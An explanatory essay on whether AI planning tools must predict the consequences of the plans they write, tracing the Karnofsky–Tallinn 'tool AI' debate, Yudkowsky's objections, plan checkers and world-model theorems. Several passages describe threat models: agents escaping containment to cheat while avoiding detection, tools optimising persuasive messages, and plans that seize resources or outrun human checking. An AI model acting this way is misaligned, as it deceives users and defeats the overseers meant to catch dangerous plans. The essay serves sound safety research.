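# Whether AI tools that write plans must predict what happens when the plans are carried out

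## What a planning tool is and how the dispute about it began

A planning tool is a computer system that works out how to reach a goal and gives the plan to people, who decide whether to act on it. Route finders are the most familiar kind. Newer AI systems write plans for much more open-ended goals, such as treating a patient or running an experiment. Since 2011, people who worry about AI safety have argued over how much safer such a system is because it only writes plans. Much of the argument is about whether a tool can write good plans without predicting what will happen when somebody follows them. If it can't, it shares many of the mechanisms of the autonomous systems that supporters of planning tools hoped to avoid. A tool that doesn't need such predictions leaves somebody else to notice when a plan is dangerous.

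### Plans, planners and agents

A plan is a sequence or branching set of actions that a person or program proposes to reach a goal. The list of turns between a driver's house and the airport is a simple plan. A treatment recommendation usually branches. It might be to give an antibiotic for three days, then stop if the fever has gone or change the drug if it hasn't. A laboratory protocol lists which substances to mix, in what amounts, at what temperature and for how long.

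A planner is a system that outputs plans but does not carry them out. An agent chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal, adjusting as results come in. A phone that displays directions is a planner, while a self-driving car that follows those directions, brakes for a pedestrian and detours around a closed road is an agent. Both may run the same routing software. Usage varies, and *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), a paper on restricting what AI systems can do, acknowledges that the field has no standard definition of an AI agent and focuses on language models that can operate other software.

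A system's outcome model is whatever it uses to predict what an action or plan will bring about. A route finder's outcome model is a map with distances and traffic speeds, which it uses to estimate when each route would get the driver there. A system that recommends treatments may use a statistical model of how earlier patients fared. A language model's outcome model, to the extent it has one, is somewhere in the patterns it learned from text, and nobody can simply read it off. Outcome models also cover only some of a plan's effects. The route finder's covers arrival times but not whether traffic on a short cut will disturb the sleep of people who live along it.

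### A general AI that works like Google Maps

The dispute began while Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was assessing the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). This small nonprofit wanted to make sure a future superhuman AI would be "friendly", meaning that its goals would fit human ones. On 10 May 2011, Karnofsky phoned Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. The conversation continued by email until 24 June, and Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) agreed to publish all of it.

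Karnofsky suggested on the phone that if a computer can calculate how the world will look after different possible actions, its designers can have it report the answer and do nothing else. Tallinn replied that the calculation also had to be safe, since a powerful enough machine might turn the whole planet into computing hardware just to produce or test its answer. Three days later Karnofsky reduced the idea to two lines of code, one that predicts the result of a hypothetical action from a body of data and one that prints the prediction. He saw no need for special protective mechanisms around such a program, but he thought it would be "enormously dangerous" because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted.

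The comparison with Google Maps came on 15 May. The user states a goal, and the program returns instructions together with a picture of where they lead. The user can add constraints, and the program revises its instructions. It does not drive the car unless somebody goes to the trouble of connecting it to one. Tallinn wanted to know what guaranteed that so capable a system would stay within those limits, and on 18 May Karnofsky answered with a longer piece of pseudocode (a sketch of a program that no computer could run as it stands). The two men called the imagined system GMAGI, for "Google Maps AGI", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine that can take on any intellectual task. Line by line, it works like this:

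1. Read the user's request and build a utility function from it. A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes closer to what the user asked for. Karnofsky assumed that the program would be about as good as a person at grasping what a speaker wants.
2. Take an action from a fixed list of all possible actions and predict its outcome, using a fixed set of data larger than any human could process. Karnofsky named this step `prediction_function`.
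3. Score the predicted outcome with the utility function.
4. If the score beats the best so far, keep this action as the new leader. Go back to step 2 until the list runs out.
5. Report the leading action. The report breaks the action into parts and displays predictions for different times and under different assumptions.

In symbols, the program looks for

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \in A} \; U_r\big(f(a, D)\big)$$

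where $A$ is the list of actions, $D$ the data, $f$ the prediction function and $U_r$ the utility function built from request $r$. Suppose the request is to reach the airport quickly and the list holds three routes. The prediction function returns 40, 35 and 50 minutes, the utility function ranks shorter times higher, the loop ends with the 35-minute route in the lead, and the report draws it on a map. Now change the request to "cure this disease". The loop stays exactly as it was, but $f$ has to foresee chemistry, hospitals and the behaviour of patients.

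Karnofsky pointed out that only `prediction_function` had to do anything that people and computers could not already do in 2011, and he asked which function worried Tallinn. Tallinn named the same one, arguing that to predict well in every domain it would have to contain something able to answer almost any question. He added that a programmer could turn a machine that only reports into one that acts by writing a short loop that used the predictor to pursue some goal directly. Karnofsky replied, "Probably though not definitely," but he did not accept that predicting is itself hazardous. A machine comparing several courses of action has to estimate their consequences without performing them, as people do all the time, and he regarded the function as a formula that turns data into a forecast. Tallinn thought the function was "a rug" with every unsolved problem swept under it, and he pressed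 Karnofsky to choose whether such a machine would be truly general or truly safe.

Tallinn and Karnofsky did not settle the dispute. By the end, Tallinn put the chance that the first general AI would be a GMAGI, have no side effects and never be used to build a more dangerous kind of AI at below 10 per cent, and probably below 1. Karnofsky held that a GMAGI would be safe if its user meant well and was willing to let other people put checks on him. His position depends heavily on the report in the last line of the pseudocode, because the user and those other people would need it to see what the plan would do.

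### The public argument of 2012

Karnofsky made the case to a wider audience the next year in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), posted on the web forum LessWrong. The essay explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. One of its main objections was that the institute had neglected the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". LessWrong's glossary credits Karnofsky with coining the term "tool AI".

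The essay describes a tool and an agent as short sets of instructions that begin the same way. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the existing data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the intermediate outcomes to expect and the other actions that scored well. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate the calculation from the step that follows it in nearly all modern software, and so could write either version. Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could instead have listed its candidate answers with a score for each. A tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to deceive its user, because it has no overall aim that deception would serve. In his view, this distinguished it from the "oracle" that the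 institute's members sometimes discussed, which he understood to be an AI with its own goals that people keep confined.

He also considered the objection that good predictions need fresh data, and that gathering data is already a way of acting. He replied that the tool would work from a fixed set of data. If more data would help, the tool's output would include that finding and the reasons for it, and people would decide whether to collect the data. His underlying view of intelligence was that considering actions and scoring them are separate steps that come before acting. He found this view intuitive but said he was not highly confident of it.

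Karnofsky's proposal removes execution but keeps prediction. Both sets of instructions include a step that works out consequences, so a critic could accept that the tool never acts and still ask how that step works. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, did so in a long reply later in 2012. He allowed that a planning system might turn out to be the best design, but he objected that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase and that problems arise when someone tries to write it as mathematics. He wrote that the Google Maps AGI, taken at face value, has four "magical" components, meaning parts whose workings nobody had explained.

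Karnofsky's pseudocode covers understanding the user's wishes in a single line, and its world model is a function called `prediction_function`. Karnofsky had imagined that engineers might copy the way humans predict and run it on faster hardware. Yudkowsky doubted that there was a single algorithm to copy, because people get their best results by inventing new methods and then building machines to run them.

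The search is the third. Karnofsky's loop tries every possible action, which no real program could do. Yudkowsky said that for a route finder he would start from A\* search, a standard method that extends the most promising partial routes first, judging each by the distance covered so far plus an estimate of the distance left. Faster variants give up the guarantee of finding the best route. Search can be hard even when prediction is easy. Anyone can work out exactly where a given series of turns leaves a Rubik's Cube, but it took about thirty years of mathematics and programming to establish that twenty moves are always enough to solve one. For open-ended goals, a planner will return a decent plan that its search happened to find, so the plan depends on how the planner searches as well as on the goal.

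Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, could recommend a pawn move, but the full explanation for the move was a tree of billions of possible continuations. A report that people can follow has to leave out almost all of that tree, which requires some way of choosing what to omit.

Yudkowsky also concluded that building a planning tool takes much the same expertise as building a safe agent, because the builder has to construct a predictive model of the world and locate the user within it. He disputed that software is naturally a tool. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their stability control without user approval, and trading programs place orders far faster than a person could approve them. Karnofsky replied in the comments that developers of ordinary software regularly give people a usable view of what it is doing. Yudkowsky thought Google Maps was far too simple compared with a human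 brain to be much of a guide.

### Planning tools in late 2026

Commercial AI has mostly moved toward agents. In 2023 a LessWrong post, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing the boom in generative AI but judged that the essayist Gwern Branwen was winning the debate, having predicted that tools would lose out to systems that act for themselves. The leading models now routinely run as agents. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 pieces of software written for agents to use, traces some recent accidents to agents that could send emails, run code and alter databases. In September 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, described agents that had escaped their containment to cheat on their assigned tasks while trying to avoid detection.

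The same models also write plans for people to carry out. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes the best-documented case, in which OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity company, had GPT-5 improve a routine procedure for molecular cloning. In this procedure, biologists join pieces of DNA into a ring and get bacteria to copy it. In each of five rounds, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten ways of joining the pieces, and scientists carried them out, counted the bacterial colonies and fed the best results into the next round. GPT-5 separately proposed 13 ways of getting the DNA into the bacteria. Together, the best joining and insertion methods yielded 79 times as many correct clones as the original procedure from the same amount of DNA.

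It is hard to say how much foresight went into this. The laboratory tried 57 procedures to arrive at the two it combined, and many of the top eight joining reactions did less well when the scientists retested them. GPT-5 was a planner because it didn't carry out the experiments itself, although it revised its proposals as results came in, as an agent does. An agent also carries out its plans, and that ability is easy to add. A robot ran one of the same protocols and got a 2.13-fold improvement, compared with 2.39-fold when people ran it. In a later project, OpenAI sent GPT-5's experiment designs to an automated laboratory run by the company Ginkgo Bioworks, after software had checked that the machines could physically perform them.

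Newer models still make many mistakes in this kind of work. In *BenchBench-Cloning*, Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI systems 50 cloning tasks and ran the resulting protocols in a simulator. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 27 per cent of its attempts and solved 36 of the 50 tasks at least once in ten attempts. Many failures came from steps that looked right individually but did not work together, such as two primers (the short strands that mark out the stretch of DNA to copy) that each matched the target but stuck to each other.

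Recent proposals again favour tools. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology. He argued for purpose-built tools under human control in *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, a podcast episode the institute released in May 2026. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends, more narrowly, that systems already in use let the model propose plans and candidate actions but keep the power to authorise them outside the model.

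Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is working on Scientist AI, which is meant to have no memory or goals (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) sets out a safety argument for a design of this type. The predictor only answers questions, and ordinary software around it does the searches and database lookups, under rules that people can audit. This design still includes Karnofsky's `prediction_function`, and most of the argument is about how to keep it honest.

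## The argument, premise by premise

Suppose the manager of a flooded warehouse asks a planning tool for the cheapest way to empty it. The tool finds two plans. Plan A is to pump the water into a storm drain for $2,000, and plan B is to have tanker trucks take it away for $9,000. Solvent has leaked into the water, and the drain leads to a river that supplies a town's drinking water. Plan A correctly answers the manager's question, but carrying it out could poison the town.

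Critics of planning tools have rarely set out their case step by step, but most of it fits into five premises:

1. A plan that reaches its goal can still do serious harm.
2. The planner either weighs such harms or does not.
3. If it does, it needs an outcome model, a way of searching through plans and a standard for judging outcomes, which together do much of an agent's work.
4. If it does not, nothing inside the planner screens for danger.
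5. Nothing outside the planner will screen for danger well enough.

The conclusion is only that limiting a system to writing plans does not by itself make it safe. A tool might still be much safer than an agent, since someone can stop plan A before the pumps start, but the conclusion would be true if people too often failed to do so.

Weighing a harm means letting it count against a plan when choosing between plans, which takes more than the ability to predict it. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (posting as johnswentworth) imagines asking a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that he could build in his garage. The generator works, and he shares the design online. He never thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. The model would have told him so if he had asked, but he asked only for a generator, and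 nothing in the scenario suggests that the danger counted against the design. A planner can therefore have an excellent outcome model without using it to screen plans for harm.

### The premise about outside checks

The first four premises don't establish the conclusion on their own. A planner with no screen could still be harmless if the manager showed plan A to an engineer, who tested the water and rejected the plan. That engineer would also catch the mistakes of a planner that weighed harms badly. If outside checks are good enough, the argument fails for both kinds of planner, so it depends heavily on the fifth premise, which is the one critics most often leave unstated.

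The assumption that nobody checks the plan is easy to overlook. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a post from April 2023, asks the reader to imagine a plan drawn at random from all those that would achieve some superhuman feat of technology, such as running a copy of a human brain as fast software. Someone who knows nothing else about the plan presses a button to carry it out. The post predicts that this would very probably kill everyone, because ambitious projects are more likely to succeed if they also seize resources and remove possible opponents. This claim is far stronger than the argument needs, since one plan like plan A is enough for the first premise. But the post takes for granted that nobody reads the plan before the button is pressed.

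People who defend planning tools usually want plans to go through a checker, meaning a person, program or AI that judges a plan it did not write. They distinguish plan quality, which is how reliably and cheaply a plan reaches its stated goal, from plan safety, which is how unlikely it is to cause serious harm when carried out. The separation reply is the claim that a checker can judge safety separately from quality, so the planner need not judge safety at all. In the warehouse example, the tool would be responsible for finding that plan A is $7,000 cheaper, and the engineer for finding the solvent.

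In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, discusses the fear that an AI told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. He proposes dividing the research among many specialised systems under human oversight. Some would describe the likely consequences of each research proposal for people, and others would predict which parts people would object to, so that human reviewers knew where to look. He expects this arrangement to keep working even when the systems that propose and criticise plans are all superintelligent.

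*Superintelligence 16 tool AIs*, a set of notes that Katja Grace wrote for an online reading group, describes a simpler checker that tries to describe the major consequences of a plan someone gives it. It selects its descriptions for accuracy, not for their effect on the world, which Grace thought might make it less dangerous than other powerful search processes. This checker still needs an outcome model, as do the critic systems Drexler proposes. The separation reply therefore moves the work of foreseeing harm to a separate checker, where it may be just as hard.

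Yudkowsky states the fifth premise explicitly in *AGI Ruin*, an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website. He writes that people cannot inspect the output of an artificial general intelligence and determine whether its consequences will be good. A system cleverer than its checkers will consider options they would never think of, and its plans take effect in a world that people only partly understand. A plan that people could not have made themselves also probably depends on facts they don't know, so they can't work out everything it will do. He compares this to showing an accurate design for an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century, who could study every part and still not see why the air comes out cold.

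These are reasons to doubt that people can check plans that go beyond human knowledge, and Yudkowsky has in mind plans powerful enough to save the world. These reasons have little force against plan A, which an environmental engineer could check by sampling the water and looking up where the drain goes. So the fifth premise is false of some plans and may well be true of others. A defender of planning tools can accept Yudkowsky's reasoning about the most ambitious plans and rely on checks for the rest.

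*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a partly fictionalised account of a conversation with Wentworth, raises a different objection to checking. It concerns an AI that only lists plans for curing cancer. The narrator imagines an optimistic researcher who says he will inspect the plans and leave the unfriendly ones alone. One answer is the familiar objection that he may not be able to tell which plans are unfriendly. The other is that he may have to read an enormous number of plans before finding a good one. Wentworth thinks most possible plans don't work, and most of those that do involve gaining power in ways that people would not want.

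The second answer would apply even to a checker that never made a mistake. But it depends on most of the planner's proposals being bad, and one of the two warehouse plans may be acceptable. In the comments, the AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned the wider argument. He pointed out that its structure is the same whether the goal is to beat a chess grandmaster, where it plainly fails, or to take over the galaxy, where he was willing to suppose it succeeds. The argument lacks a reason to place curing cancer nearer to one than the other. Some commenters replied that danger rises with a task's difficulty and with how entangled it is with the real world. That seems right, but it doesn't show when inspection stops being enough.

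### Tallinn's either-or challenge

Tallinn put an older version of the dilemma to Karnofsky on 26 May 2011, eight days after Karnofsky sent him the pseudocode for the Google Maps AGI. In their published emails, Tallinn argues that the machine must be either a narrow AI or "an oracle in disguise". A narrow AI would be safe only because it is well below human level at something crucial, such as programming or predicting people. An oracle in disguise would be a general question-answerer that seems safe because the two men have only pictured it working on a narrow problem.

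He had given his reasoning the day before. If an oracle can answer questions that the planner cannot, the planner will predict badly wherever the answers matter. A planner without knowledge of toxicology cannot predict what the solvent would do to the town. To predict the results of every possible plan, it would also have to answer questions about river flow, how waterworks operate and everything else that might turn out to be relevant.

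Tallinn suspected from Karnofsky's answers that Karnofsky was describing the narrow kind. Karnofsky had said that the machine might design superweapons and cure every disease without being able to improve its own method of prediction, but he didn't accept that this made it narrow. He argued that evolution had developed the human method through millions of years of trial and error, and that perhaps nothing, however intelligent, could improve on it without a similar process. Predicting individual people might also be impossible, he argued, since people are much cleverer than insects and still can't say what a given insect will do next. And if the machine could usefully reprogram itself, its owner could choose not to have it do so.

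On 21 June Tallinn conceded the definition. From then on, they assumed that the machine could do every intellectual task, including programming, better than the best human teams. This ruled out the possibility that the machine was safe because it was weak, but they still argued over whether such a general predictor could be free of side effects.

Tallinn's challenge groups planners by ability, while the five-premise argument groups them by which harms affect their choice of plan, and the two groupings can differ. The language model in the fusion story is extremely capable, but the risk of a bomb may have no influence on its design. A program that can only model pollution in one river might reject plan A every time. Tallinn's version also leaves out the engineer and treats safety as a property of the machine, although Karnofsky had already explained to Tallinn that he was relying partly on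 other people to keep the machine's user in check.

The comparison with Google Maps made the dilemma harder to see because Karnofsky's pseudocode does not work like a real route finder. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the part of his 2012 essay in which Google Maps scores routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic. The scoring leaves out most other effects of a drive, and the route finder has no general screen for harm. Drivers can still rely on it because other people have made the roads fit to drive on and the drivers themselves watch for pedestrians.

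The pseudocode, by contrast, scores whole predicted outcomes by what the user wants, which the program is supposed to understand about as well as a person would. A person would realise that the manager does not want to poison a town, so the program would have to predict the poisoning and give plan A a lower score. That puts it among the planners that weigh harms, and it needs all the machinery described in the third premise. Google Maps is reassuring because it is simple, but the imagined program's usefulness depends on its being more complex, so experience with Google Maps is weak evidence about how the program would behave.

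### Four degrees of modelling

A planner can weigh one harm and miss another, so real planners don't divide neatly into those that weigh harms and those that don't. A goal effect is a consequence that affects whether the plan reaches its stated goal, such as how fast the water level falls. A side effect is any other consequence, harmful or not. Planners can model both kinds of effect to at least four degrees.

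In the **no modelling** case, the tool predicts nothing. It might match the words "flooded building" to a stored procedure that begins with pumping the water into the nearest drain. It cannot work out whether the pumps will cope or whether the job will cost $2,000, and can only repeat figures that came with the procedure. The manager therefore depends on the foresight of whoever wrote the procedure. If that person did not include a water test, the tool recommends plan A.

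**Goal effects only.** The tool estimates how much water there is, how quickly each method would remove it and what it would cost. Both plans empty the warehouse and plan A is cheaper, so it recommends plan A. Even a perfect model of pumps and prices would only make the tool more confident in recommending plan A, which puts the solvent in the river.

**Goal effects plus listed harms.** The designers also give the tool a list of harms to avoid. If the list includes releasing contaminated water into storm drains, and the tool has a record of the leak, it rejects plan A and recommends plan B. If the list covers only electrocution and flooding the building next door, plan A passes. Plan A also passes if the list includes contaminated water but the tool has no information about the solvent, unless the rule requires a test before any water goes down the drain. Because the tool screens for some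 dangers and not others, the third and fourth premises both apply to it.

**Open-ended consequences.** The tool traces the water from the building through the drain to the river and the town's waterworks. It also works out where the tankers would unload. Its designers don't need to have anticipated the solvent, but the tool has to find out about it, perhaps from the warehouse's inventory, and then judge how much the danger matters.

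One way to make that judgement is to put a price on harm. The tool then looks for the plan $p$ with the lowest value of

$$c(p) + \mathbb{E}[H(p)]$$

where $c(p)$ is the cost of the plan and $\mathbb{E}[H(p)]$ is the harm to expect from it, in dollars, averaged over the ways things could turn out. A tool that models only goal effects leaves out the second term. Suppose plan B does no harm, while plan A has a 1 per cent chance of contaminating the town's supply, at a cost of $1 million. Plan A's expected harm is $10,000, which brings its total to $12,000, and the tool recommends plan B at $9,000. If the tool puts the chance at half a per cent, plan A's total is only $7,000 and it wins. The recommendation turns on a small difference in a probability that is hard to estimate. It also turns on whether money is the right measure, since many people would rule out a plan that might poison a town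 whatever it saved. Open-ended modelling gives a planner the best chance of catching a harm that nobody listed, but its designers then have to get both the predictions and the standard right.

### Carrying out a plan and showing it to someone

All four degrees concern the effects of carrying out the plan, but showing it to somebody also has effects. Solvent enters the river if the manager carries out plan A. Even if they only read it, the words "storm drain" may remind them of the leak, or they may be so pleased with the price that they stop looking for problems. A tool needs information about water and chemicals to predict the first kind of effect, and about the manager to predict the second.

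Karnofsky's `prediction_function` could estimate either what would happen if people implemented the action or what would happen if the computation output it. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* asked which it does. The answer affects which plan ranks highest. Grace gives the example of a user who wants paperclips. One tool could search for the plan that would make the most paperclips if the user followed it. Another could search for the message that would lead to the most paperclips if the user read it, which gives persuasive messages an advantage. The first tool would still rank an excellent plan highest even if it sounded so bad that the user was sure to refuse it.

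A commenter on Grace's notes suggested building the first kind on purpose and called it "Ivory Tower AI". It would reason as though it had magical control over what the user does, then write out the plan by fixed rules, without considering how the user might respond. Drexler similarly holds that a system can offer good options without optimising them to bring about a particular choice.

Designing a tool this way removes one motive for hiding a danger, but as Grace points out, the user may still fail to notice the perverse way a plan would work out. The five-premise argument does not depend on deception. A tool could describe plan A honestly and in full detail to a manager who doesn't know where the drain goes.

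## Whether making a good plan already requires predicting its results

The tool that recommends plan A for the flooded warehouse misses the solvent, but it still has to predict that the pumps will empty the building and that the job will cost $2,000. Anyone who wants a planning tool with no outcome model would have to show that it can find good plans without predicting even this much. The methods of classical planning, one of the oldest branches of AI, consist largely of prediction, so they don't help to show this. Stored plans, habits learned by trial and error, and language models look more promising.

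### Chaining actions together

A classical planner represents the world as a list of facts and an action as a change to the list. The usual way of writing actions down comes from STRIPS, a program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute described in 1971. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before anyone can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, illustrate a modern version of the format with a truck that takes a package from Paris to London. A slightly fuller version of their example needs three actions:

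| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | Truck in Paris; package in Paris | Package in truck | Package in Paris |
| Drive | Truck in Paris; route from Paris to London | Truck in London | Truck in Paris |
| Unload | Truck in London; package in truck | Package in London | Package in truck |

A planner can search forward from the start. The truck and the package are both in Paris, so loading is possible. The planner crosses off "package in Paris" and writes down "package in truck". Driving replaces "truck in Paris" with "truck in London", and unloading then puts the package in London, which was the goal. Every step follows the same rule. If $s$ is the current set of facts, the set after action $a$ is

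$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a)$$

where $\text{del}(a)$ contains the facts that the action makes false and $\text{add}(a)$ the facts that it makes true. All other facts stay as they were.

The planner can also work backward from the goal. Only unloading puts the package in London, so the planner replaces the goal with the preconditions of unloading: the truck in London and the package inside it. Driving from Paris would bring the truck to London with the package still inside, so the planner now needs a loaded truck in Paris. Loading achieves that, and it can be done immediately because the truck and the package are both in Paris. The planner has found the same plan without simulating the journey from the start, but it chose each action for its listed effects, so it relied on the same predictions.

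Whoever wrote the table predicted what each action does by itself, and the planner predicts what the actions do in combination. Writing such a table takes much more work for a laboratory or a flooded building, and its writers usually leave out effects irrelevant to the goals they have in mind. For example, this table omits the fuel the truck burns and the people it wakes.

### Plans worked out in advance

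Many useful planners hardly search at all. A plan library is a collection of complete procedures, each with a description of the situations it suits, like the emergency checklists in a cockpit. The planner only has to find the procedure that fits. A hierarchical planner uses recipes that break large tasks into smaller ones, so that "deliver a package" becomes "bring a truck to the package, load it, drive, unload", and another recipe covers bringing the truck. The people who wrote these procedures did most of the predicting, or learned from experience what worked, before anyone stated the current goal. *what environment properties select agents for world modeling*, a LessWrong post, describes the extreme case as a glorified look-up table, a system that gets its entire policy during development or training and never changes it afterward.

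Stored plans go wrong when the situation changes in a way that the people who wrote them didn't consider. If the tunnel under the Channel closes, a classical planner can remove that route from its list of facts and look for another, provided the list also includes ferries. A library with only the tunnel plan will keep returning it, or will return nothing if the plan's description says the tunnel must be open.

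Prediction matters again in case-based planning, in which a program adapts an old plan to a new case. A program that has planned a shipment of books to London might reuse the plan for a crate of vaccine, changing only the name of the cargo. The new plan looks good, but whether the vaccine is still cold when it arrives depends on the weather and the length of the drive. The only ways to find out are to predict the temperature or to send a crate and measure it.

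Sending a crate and measuring it is trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and gradually favours actions that score well. It learns a policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation. Nobody has to predict the results, because the program learns from thousands of actual attempts. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) connect this approach with the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour could emerge from a loop of acting and sensing, with no internal picture of the world. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that programs without an explicit model now handle a wide range of tasks.

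Brooks's argument suits agents better than planners. A robot that drifts off course can sense this and correct itself, so it may need little foresight. A planner hands over its plan before anyone carries it out. The plan can include what a doctor should do if the fever hasn't gone after three days, but only if the planner allows for that possibility in advance. Trial and error also requires attempts that can be repeated and failures that do little harm. The laboratory that worked with GPT-5 could try dozens of cloning procedures and keep the best. The warehouse manager gets only one attempt, and a bad plan may poison a town.

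### The good regulator theorem

The best-known attempt to prove that control requires a model dates from 1970. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a regulator, such as an airport's control tower, and the system it regulates, such as the aircraft around it. An event $s$ in the system and a response $r$ from the regulator together determine an outcome $z$. Conant and Ashby counted regulation as successful when it minimises the entropy of the outcomes,

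$$H(Z) = -\sum_{z} p(z)\log p(z)$$

which is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes become more varied. They proved that the simplest regulator to reach the minimum always gives the same response to the same event. In their notation there is a mapping $h: S \to R$ from events to responses, and this mapping is what makes the regulator a "model" of the system.

To prove this, suppose that one of the best possible regulators sometimes answers an event with one response and sometimes with another, and that the two lead to different outcomes. It could make the outcomes less varied by using the response with the more common outcome a little more often. But no regulator can improve on the best possible one, so the two responses must lead to the same outcome, and the regulator can drop either of them without changing the outcome.

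This result is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. Conant and Ashby noted that some equally successful regulators aren't models, though they called those unnecessarily complex. Richens and colleagues point out that the mapping can also be constant, so a heater with one fixed setting counts as a model of the house if that setting keeps the temperature as steady as possible. The temperature needn't be a good one either, since a room's temperature has zero entropy if it is always 45 degrees.

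In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved a replacement theorem that applies to every successful regulator in their framework. An observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses. These beliefs depend partly on how the observer chooses to look at the system, and they may be trivial, so the theorem can cover even the simple artificial creatures that do their jobs with no visible model. A planning tool could therefore have a model in this sense and still be unable to forecast anything its user wants to know.

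### Recovering a model from competent behaviour

More recent theorems assume more about what a system can do and reach stronger conclusions. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers systems that keep making good decisions after the world changes. One example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment. The doctor can't learn by making random decisions and seeing who gets better, so to do well, the doctor must already know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

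Richens and Everitt represented the world as a network of variables, with arrows from causes to effects. One variable is the utility, which the system is trying to raise. They proved that, in almost all such networks, someone who knew the system's best decision under each of a large set of changes could reconstruct the arrows and probabilities for everything that influences the utility. If the decisions fall slightly short of the best, the reconstruction is approximate, with errors that grow in proportion to the shortfall. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, explains the intuition that, to keep the utility high whatever changes, the system has to know how the utility's direct causes affect it, then how their causes affect them, and so on back through the network.

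The family of changes includes interventions on every variable in the environment, far more than a real system could be expected to handle. The proof also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the environment, as when a program labels a photograph, but people carry out plans to affect something. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extended the result to agents whose actions do change their environment.

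In the 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues, the world stays fixed and the goal varies. The world has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. The probability that a given action leads from one state to another is fixed, and every state can be reached from every other. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals or a choice between such sequences. For instance, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The theorem applies to agents whose chance of success on every such goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance.

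Under these assumptions, the agent's choices determine an estimate $\hat{P}$ of the probability $P$ that a given action leads from one given state to another, and the error satisfies

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an event with an even chance of happening and an agent that always does as well as possible, the estimate of that chance is off by at most 0.1 if the agent can handle 51 subgoals, and by at most 0.05 if it can handle 201. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, the estimate is still within about 0.14 at 51 subgoals.

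The estimate comes from offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose that an action works 35 per cent of the time and the agent will try it 20 times. Its first move commits it to aiming for either at most $k$ successes or more than $k$. A perfect agent chooses "more than $k$" when $k$ is 6 or less. It switches at 7, because seven or fewer successes are now more likely than not. Seven out of 20 is 35 per cent, so we can infer the probability from where it switches. An agent whose choices didn't reflect this probability would switch in the wrong place and fail too often.

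Richens and colleagues tried the method on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption. The recovered probabilities still became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

Short-sighted agents are an exception. If an agent only ever has to reach its goal with its next action, its choices can be perfect without revealing anything about the probabilities. This exception rarely helps designers of planning tools, since plans worth asking for usually have several steps. The theorem also applies to a planner that would answer every such goal with a full branching plan, because that plan, like an agent's policy, gives an action for each situation.

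Richens and colleagues add that their theorem shows only that the policy contains a model, not whether the agent plans with it. A look-up table large enough to cover all these goals would contain the same information, even though whoever compiled the table had done the predicting. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* raises the question of whether a system that reliably steers the world must also contain a search process, which the theorem does not answer.

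The bound is also weak for rare events. With 51 subgoals and a perfect agent, it allows an error of about 2 percentage points on an event whose true probability is 1 per cent. In the warehouse example, the choice between the two plans depended on whether the risk to the town's water was 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent. The theorem doesn't require even a very capable agent to distinguish between these two risks.

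Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to agents that choose partly at random and can't see the whole state of the world. He also showed that for deterministic agents in a fully visible world, the result holds even with goals that offer a choice between only two sequences. He notes a gap in the extension to hidden states. If goals concern what the agent observes rather than what is true, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. For example, a planner whose goal is for the manager to report a dry warehouse might need to predict only the report.

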